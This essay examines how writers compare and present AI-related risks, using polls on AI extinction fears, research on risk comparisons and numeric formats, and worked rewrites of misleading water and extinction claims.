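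Elga and colleagues consider two risks, one that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and another that it has a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance from 4% to 9% helps more than raising the second from 40% to 80%, although it sounds much less useful. The first option gives humanity a 9% × 40% = 3.6% chance of surviving both risks, and the second gives it a 4% × 80% = 3.2% chance.

Participants sensibly gave more money to risks that were cheaper to reduce, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the chance of *avoiding* each disaster didn't help, and neither did adding the factor by which full funding would multiply that chance. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59% failed the attention check in the version that included them, compared with about 34% in the others.

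This may matter less for AI and nuclear war. The experiment used randomly generated risks, some of them close to 100%, and multiplying the chances of survival matters much less when survival is likely. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% from AI and 1% from nuclear war. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point gives a 95.04% chance of surviving both, and cutting the nuclear risk by one point gives 95.00%. The better choice then depends mainly on how many percentage points of risk the money removes, which participants were better at taking into account.

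Spreading money too evenly could still leave the total risk higher than necessary, and a sentence that lists three dangers side by side might encourage it. But in practice, the first million dollars spent on a problem often does more good than the hundredth, which makes a more even split easier to justify than in the experiment, where every dollar had the same effect. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each with its effect on the total risk, to spare them the mental multiplication. The researchers haven't tested this, and their participants were members of the public, not officials.

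### What polls find

People asked to name likely causes of extinction mention nuclear war and pandemics far more often than AI. In mid-2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to list three things that could cause extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 42% of the public would name nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. When the polling company YouGov gave people a list of options in 2023, 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people don't think of AI until they see it on a list, while others think of it but worry about sounding silly. A reader who already fears nuclear war and takes "alongside" to mean "as likely as" would have to raise their estimate of AI risk considerably.

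When pollsters ask about AI alone, the share of Americans who seem worried ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters. Quinnipiac found the highest share, and the lowest comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Three of the others are YouGov polls, including one for Yahoo News reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The polling company Public First conducted another for Politico, and *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives its breakdown.

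| What people said | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | September 2026 | Quinnipiac University |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | September 2026 | Sputnik |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | October 2025 | SmarterArticles |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | 2023 | YouGov |
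| Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% | March 2026 | YouGov |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | May–June 2026 | Jain |

A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a forum post about polls on AI risk, points out that the word "concerned" mixes how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably say "very concerned".

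"Likely" is not much clearer, because many people probably use "somewhat likely" for chances well below one half, as users of Scotland's avalanche forecasts did with "likely". If 53% of Americans thought AI would probably destroy humanity, the median American estimate would be above 50%. An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, with a different sample and different questions, found a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the most common answer was about 1%. Even 15% is more than seven times the 2% that American graduates gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

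The answer options also affect survey results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that many people choose a middle option when one is offered, as 37% did in a Pew survey. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones, so wording can change the size of a majority without changing which side is larger.

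News outlets can choose different figures from the same poll. In the Politico poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one and 7% saw none. Sputnik led with the 78% who saw any risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that "about two-thirds" saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) apparently described the same answers as fear, although someone can see a moderate risk without being afraid of it.

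The table is also a poor guide to change over time. Its two highest figures come from September 2026, just after a public dispute in which AI company employees warned of extinction, but those polls asked different questions from the earlier ones. Repeated questions are a better guide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Much of the increase in concern therefore seems to be among liberals.

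People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely treat it as a priority. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, so only about 2% thought it likely and listed AI. Some voters may have said "likely" without giving it much thought, and others may believe that politicians can do more about the cost of living than about AI.

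## How to convey scale without distorting it

Most of the best-known comparisons about AI began with a genuine estimate. They misled people because of what a writer compared the estimate to, or because others repeated it without stating its conditions.

| Claim | Choice that misled | Direction of error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt uses ten times the electricity of a Google search | Old estimates for both, given only as a ratio | Overstates a short prompt's energy about tenfold | Give current watt-hours for both |
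| An email uses a bottle of water | An extreme energy estimate, repeated without its conditions | Overstates, probably by 18 to 180 times | Name the model and count the water again |
| A prompt uses five drops of water | A boundary that stops at the data centre | Understates about fourfold | Add the power plants |
| A prompt uses nine seconds of television | A per-use figure for the median text prompt | Right for that prompt, but too low for heavy use | Add a mean and a total |
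| Data centres in seven states use more water than California's cities | Setting withdrawals beside a city's demand | Overstates more than tenfold | Compare consumption with consumption |
| Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction | The question with the highest answers, minus the word "disempowerment" | Overstates what researchers said; unknown for the risk | Quote the question and the spread of answers |
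| Extinction from AI is on a par with nuclear war | Reading a call for priority as a statement of size | Unknown | Say whether the comparison is about odds, harm or priority |

The errors run in both directions, so a reader can't correct them by routinely doubting alarming figures, or by routinely doubting reassuring ones.

Unlike energy and water use, which companies can meter, the chance of extinction can't be measured. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Neither has a track record of such predictions that anyone could check. A writer can bring a claim about energy or water closer to a measurement, but can improve a claim about the odds of extinction only by reporting more accurately what particular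 people think.

### A ranking for chemical plants

Much of the advice on comparing risks comes from the chemical industry, whose managers had to explain their emissions to people living nearby. *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Sandman and Slovic, 1988), part of a manual for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, sorts 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks, from most to least acceptable to the public. The right-hand column applies these categories to AI.

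| Rank | Kinds of comparison | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times; a risk and an official standard; different estimates of one risk | The median Gemini prompt used 33 times as much energy a year earlier |
| 2 | Acting and not acting; alternative solutions; the same risk in other places | Air cooling and evaporative cooling at one site |
| 3 | Average and peak risk; one source of a harm and all its sources | A data centre's water use on an average day and in July |
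| 4 | Risk and cost; risk and benefit; risks to workers and to neighbours; other risks from the same source; other causes of the same disease | Water per dollar spent on AI |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | AI and a plane crash |

The authors based the ranking on their experience, not on experiments. They reasoned that people resent a comparison that seems to decide for them whether a risk is acceptable. In their main example, a manager tells a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than the drive to the meeting. The audience also hears that a smaller risk must be more acceptable and that people who drive have lost their right to object. Neither claim follows, because driving is voluntary, familiar and partly under the driver's control.

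Covello, Sandman and Slovic didn't forbid the lower-ranked comparisons. To make a reassuring comparison more credible, they suggested that the manager admit the company's stake and point people to sources with other biases.

The ranking orders comparisons by how readily people will accept them, not by how well they inform. The 33-fold fall in the energy used by Google's median prompt belongs in the top rank, but part of that fall could come from users moving to a smaller model. A comparison in the bottom rank could convey size accurately and still annoy its audience.

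### The ranking fails its tests

Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four groups of people to judge the manual's 14 example statements. According to Johnson (2003), in *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons*, participants imagined that a friend who managed a factory was preparing a talk for local residents, and rated each statement on qualities such as clarity and reassurance. The ratings did not correlate with the manual's ranking. Comparisons of unrelated risks, which the manual ranked last, did relatively well.

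Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), two of whom had helped write the ranking, replied in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* Their lesson was "test your messages", and they accepted that critics of unrelated comparisons might have been mistaken. But they pointed out that Roth and colleagues had used a single, calm scenario, and they expected unrelated comparisons to do worse with an angry audience. The stated purpose of the manual's unrelated comparison was also "only to put the risk in context", whereas many real ones are used to argue that people should accept the risk.

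A mock trial supported this caution. The 117 participants acted as jurors in a case against a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. Everyone learned that three years at the school raised a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million. A second group also saw a table of larger risks, such as 170 in a million from drinking a diet soft drink every day, and a defence expert's conclusion that the school was safe. A third group saw all of this and then an opposing expert's rebuttal.

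| Information | Participants | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asbestos risk alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| With the comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| With the comparisons and a rebuttal | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons made the risk seem smaller, and the rebuttal cancelled that effect. The groups were small, and based on the reported percentages, the difference between 54% and 30% would be statistically significant only in a one-tailed test.

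The rebuttal argued that exposure could sometimes be far above average, that the asbestos brought no benefit, and that the children hadn't chosen the risk. It missed the simpler objection that the soft-drink figure covers a lifetime of daily drinks, while the asbestos figure covers three years at school. The printed figures make the drinks look about 740 times as dangerous. Averaged over a 70-year lifetime, the soft-drink risk is about 2.4 deaths per million for each year of drinking, compared with 0.08 for each year at the school, a ratio of about 32. The school still looks much safer, but the mismatched periods exaggerated the difference more than twentyfold.

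Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's environmental agency, later tested both of the reply's explanations for the ranking's failure. In *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003), more than 200 New Jersey residents read either the original calm scenario or one about a dispute over a local factory. The ranking failed in both scenarios. For *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (2004), Johnson added the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you" to some of the comparisons shown to 303 residents. The added sentence didn't lower their ratings, and they were about equally likely to suspect an attempt at persuasion whether or not they had read it.

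The comparisons also had little influence. In the 2004 study, they raised people's estimates of the factory's benefits but didn't significantly lower their estimates of its risks. *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (Johnson, 2002) repeated the asbestos trial, and the comparisons and the rebuttal moved opinions in the same directions as before, but by much less. Jurors' general beliefs mattered more than the comparisons did, including whether they thought exposure to a carcinogen eventually leads to cancer.

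Some evidence supports the ranking. In two focus groups totaling 22 people, participants said they disliked comparisons of industrial risks with smoking or driving. People may object more strongly when they hear such a comparison in a meeting than when they read it in a questionnaire. But individuals' preferences in the surveys varied so widely that no single ranking could have fit them all.

None of these studies measured whether people had a more accurate idea of a risk's size afterwards. The positive ratings for unrelated comparisons therefore show only that a writer can't assume readers will resent a comparison between AI and a plane crash, not that the comparison is informative.

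### Sandman's checklist

Sandman (1993), in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, replaced the ranks with nine questions. Only one concerns accuracy, and it asks whether the communicator is sure of the data on both sides. The others concern motives and reception:

- whether the benchmark causes less outrage than the risk under discussion, for example because it is natural, voluntary or familiar
- whether the aim is to make the size clear or to "show up" opponents
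- whether the communicator, if worried about the risk, would find the comparison useful or irritating
- whether it seems to settle in advance if the risk is acceptable
- whether it is homely, snide or slightly humorous
- whether it will look self-serving, and if so, whether the communicator has admitted to having a stake
- how sensitive the situation is, and how the communicator gets on with the audience
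- whether the audience is likely to resent it, and whether the goal is to be right or to communicate

Google's comparison of searches with cheeseburgers would have done badly on several items on the checklist. Johnson's results suggest that the checklist does not reliably predict how people will react, but it is useful for catching a writer's own bias. Sandman treats including risks smaller than the one under discussion as a sign of good faith. The asbestos table included no smaller risks, and the comparisons of AI's water use with almond milk and golf used only larger benchmarks.

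### Numbers that readers can use

Describing sizes in words introduces its own bias, even though it avoids these difficulties. *Words or numbers?*, a review of trials on communicating the side effects of medicines, pooled ten comparisons of how likely readers thought the effects were. Those given verbal descriptions thought the side effects more likely than those given numbers did, by 0.8 to 1.4 points on a rating scale. *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, likewise concludes that numbers can improve understanding and trust and reduce overestimates of risk. These benefits depend on readers being able to use the numbers, so the review recommends doing the arithmetic for them and helping them see whether a number is good or bad.

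Rounding also helps. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (2022), Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein showed 1,047 Americans three news stories with either exact numbers, such as 41,282, or numbers rounded to one digit, such as 40,000. They then asked participants to recall the numbers and use them in calculations. They counted an answer as approximately correct if it was within 10% of the *exact* figure, even for people who had seen only the rounded one. Participants who saw round numbers still recalled more of the figures approximately (68% against 49%) and got more of the calculations approximately right (60% against 27%). Many of the largest errors came from getting the number of digits wrong, such as remembering 40,108 as 4,000, which is the same kind of mistake as confusing watt-hours with kilowatt-hours.

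Nguyen and colleagues had adjusted the figures so that rounding never changed one by more than 10%, but rounding to one digit can otherwise change a number by as much as a third, as when 1.5 becomes 2. Rounding to two digits keeps the error within 5%, and about 80% of the 72 people in a follow-up survey found two or three digits acceptable. Rounding also avoids false precision. The Washington Post's figure of 519 mL for an email looks like a measurement, but it came from an extrapolation that was probably off by a factor of at least 18.

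A probability should also come with the period and group it applies to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* describes a doctor who tells patients that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30–50% of patients will have a problem, but some patients think they will have problems in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. "A 10% chance of extinction" can be misread in a similar way, because readers have to guess whether it covers a decade, a century or all of the future.

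### A procedure

These findings and the AI cases suggest eight steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Match the boundaries and periods of the two quantities, and state them | Arithmetic, plus expert guidance on stating the period and group |
| 2. Give a per-use figure and a total | Reasoning; experiments have tested the two separately |
| 3. Use one benchmark larger than the quantity and one smaller | Reasoning, with indirect support from the asbestos trial |
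| 4. Round to two digits | A large experiment, though it tested one digit |
| 5. State the range | Experiments on trust, but not on whether readers understand the size better |
| 6. Show odds in two formats | Experiments on how each format feels; advice on combining them conflicts |
| 7. Say who gave the estimate and what the question was | Reasoning |
| 8. Test the result on readers | Experts' predictions of readers' reactions failed in three studies |

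The steps that rest on reasoning aren't necessarily the weakest. Reasoning is enough to show that three years at school and a lifetime of soft drinks are different periods, but only an experiment can show whether readers notice the mismatch or benefit when a writer corrects it.

For the second step, the writer should calculate the total from the mean, not the median. The third step applies Sandman's question about smaller risks to any kind of quantity. Readers who see only larger benchmarks will probably think a quantity is small, as the jurors did, and those who see only smaller ones will probably think it is large. Nobody seems to have tested whether showing both kinds removes the bias.

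Stating a range harms readers' trust less than many writers fear. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports that most earlier studies found no loss of trust from a numerical range, although vaguely admitting "some uncertainty" sometimes reduced it. The range also has to be informative. Expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI run from about zero to 99%, which covers nearly every possible answer, so it is better to give the middle half of a group's answers or the share above some threshold.

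The sixth step, giving a frequency alongside the percentage, is the most doubtful. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* recommends pairing a percentage with a frequency out of 10,000, because the frequency makes the same risk feel higher and using both should balance the reader's impression. The medical guidance says that giving both adds no advantage, and 7 of the 14 people who discussed the point in the COVID-19 interviews found frequencies hard to understand. The two recommendations partly reflect different aims, since a second format could make a reader's impression more balanced without making the number any clearer. Extinction adds a further problem, because "50 in 1,000" should refer to 50 of something, and there is only one future. A writer can still put the frequency in brackets with little harm, but should avoid "1 in 20", which tends to make a risk seem larger.

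Testing needn't be expensive. A writer could show a draft about water use to a few dozen people, then ask how much water a hundred prompts use and whether that figure includes water used by power plants. If many answers are wrong by a factor of ten, the draft needs more work. To find out whether the comparison itself helped, the writer should show half of the readers a version without it.

### A water claim, rewritten

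The original claim is that writing one email with ChatGPT uses a bottle of water. An accurate replacement could read:

A typical text prompt to a chatbot uses roughly 1 to 15 millilitres of water, or between 20 drops and a tablespoon. At most about a third of this cools the data centre, and the rest evaporates at power plants. The lower figure combines Google's 2025 measurements with average water use at American power plants. The higher one is a 2026 estimate by Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's use of water. Neither includes training the model or making the chips, and long documents, videos and coding agents can need far more. At these rates, a billion prompts a day would use 1 to 15 million litres, enough to fill between about half an Olympic swimming pool and six pools. That is less than 1% of the water that all American data centres and the power plants supplying them consumed on an average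 day in 2023.

The drops and the tablespoon are the smaller and larger benchmarks for one prompt, and the swimming pools and the industry's total are the benchmarks for a billion prompts. A town's household use would have been more familiar than the industry's total, but it would have mixed water withdrawal with water consumption.

The range is wide because experts disagree, and giving only 1 mL or only 15 mL would hide that disagreement. The lower total is probably too low because it multiplies the number of prompts by a median rather than a mean. A headline has room only for "A typical chatbot prompt uses between 20 drops and a tablespoon of water", which leaves out the total but is still far closer to the truth than saying a prompt uses a bottle.

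None of this would help a town decide on a new data centre, because the town needs peak figures for that site.

### An extinction claim, rewritten

The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction, as if they had built a plane and expected it to crash, could become:

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 655 AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%. About four in ten researchers said 10% or more, and a quarter said about 20% or more. Two versions of the question without a deadline had medians of 5% and 10%. On similar questions about extinction alone by 2100, people with good forecasting records gave a median of 0.38%, and a sample of American adults gave about 15%. All these figures are opinions about something that has never happened, and roughly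 one in seven of the researchers invited to the AI Impacts survey took part.

The rewritten claim starts with the 100-year question because it is the only one of the three with a time limit. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points. Since a probability can't be below zero, at least a quarter of respondents must have answered 19.9% or higher. The mean was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, so the median alone would not have shown how worried some researchers are.

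Other people's estimates of the same risk are better benchmarks than the plane because they concern nearly the same event and period, and because they show readers that informed people disagree. They are imperfect, since neither group's question covered a loss of power short of extinction. The public's figure is especially unreliable because people's answers can change so much with the response format.

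Percentages appear only for odds, while shares of researchers are written in words. In the COVID-19 interviews, three of eight people mistook figures comparing a person's risk with other people's for the person's actual risk, for example reading "75% of people have a higher risk than you" as a 75% risk. A sentence such as "41% of researchers said 10%" could lead readers to make the same mistake.

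### The advocate's objection

An advocate might reply that nobody will share a paragraph like these or be persuaded by a balanced comparison. Experiments by Kerr and colleagues partly support this. The researchers rewrote official texts that argued for COVID-19 vaccines and for a new nuclear power station, adding drawbacks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. British adults then read either the persuasive version or the balanced one.

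For vaccines, readers trusted the two versions about equally and had the same intentions to get vaccinated after reading either one. For nuclear power, readers trusted the balanced text slightly more (4.9 against 4.7 out of 7), but readers of the persuasive text supported the power station more. Without a group that read neither text, it is unclear whether the persuasive text raised support, the balanced text lowered it, or both.

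The balanced texts did best with people who were initially neutral or hostile, who trusted them more than the persuasive texts and argued with them less. Only the keenest supporters of vaccines, about 14% of the sample, found the persuasive version slightly more trustworthy. Balance may therefore hurt an advocate who wants to rouse existing supporters, but it will probably help one who needs to reach sceptics. The studies tested only messages in favour of something, so a warning about AI might work differently.

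The objection also depends on a one-sided comparison keeping its effect. In the asbestos trial, the effect disappeared once someone answered the comparison, and public claims about AI rarely go unanswered for long. When the defence's expert in Johnson's version raised the likely criticisms first and dismissed them, the rebuttal had less effect or none. Stating a claim's boundary and range could protect an advocate in a similar way, because readers would already know that the figure includes power plants when a critic pointed it out.

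Poor explanations can alienate people too. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that about a third of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said communication by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical. Nearly all of that third blamed messages they couldn't understand, and most thought key information was missing. People aren't always right about why they changed their minds, but sceptical people like these are the ones an advocate most needs to persuade.

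Accurate numbers don't necessarily put people off, either. *Numeric social-media posts engage people with climate science* analysed more than eight million posts by climate scientists on Twitter and over 17,000 posts and comments on Reddit. Including at least one numeral increased sharing by up to 31.7%, although it reduced likes by 5.2%. In an experiment with 212 people, numerals describing the consequences of climate change also increased trust. The researchers couldn't tell whether people had thought about the numbers or had only taken them as a sign of expertise. If people only took them as a sign of expertise, a false number would spread just as well, as the bottle of water figure did.

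There is less evidence on AI itself. The audience at the Harvard talk gave higher estimates of extinction risk afterwards, even though the moderator had raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may understand human values better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also found that people became more confident in their estimates. But the audience was self-selected and there was no comparison group, so this is weak evidence about balanced messages in general.

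If an accurate comparison fails to alarm people about the water used by a single prompt, that is probably because the amount is small. An advocate with a good case can usually cite a better fact, such as a town's peak demand for water or the quarter of researchers who put the catastrophic risk from AI at about 20% or more. The size of a risk may also not be what people most want to hear about. Johnson's studies confirmed an older finding that citizens care far more about what is being done to reduce a risk than about how large it is, and people responded especially favourably to a factory's promise to keep looking for reductions.
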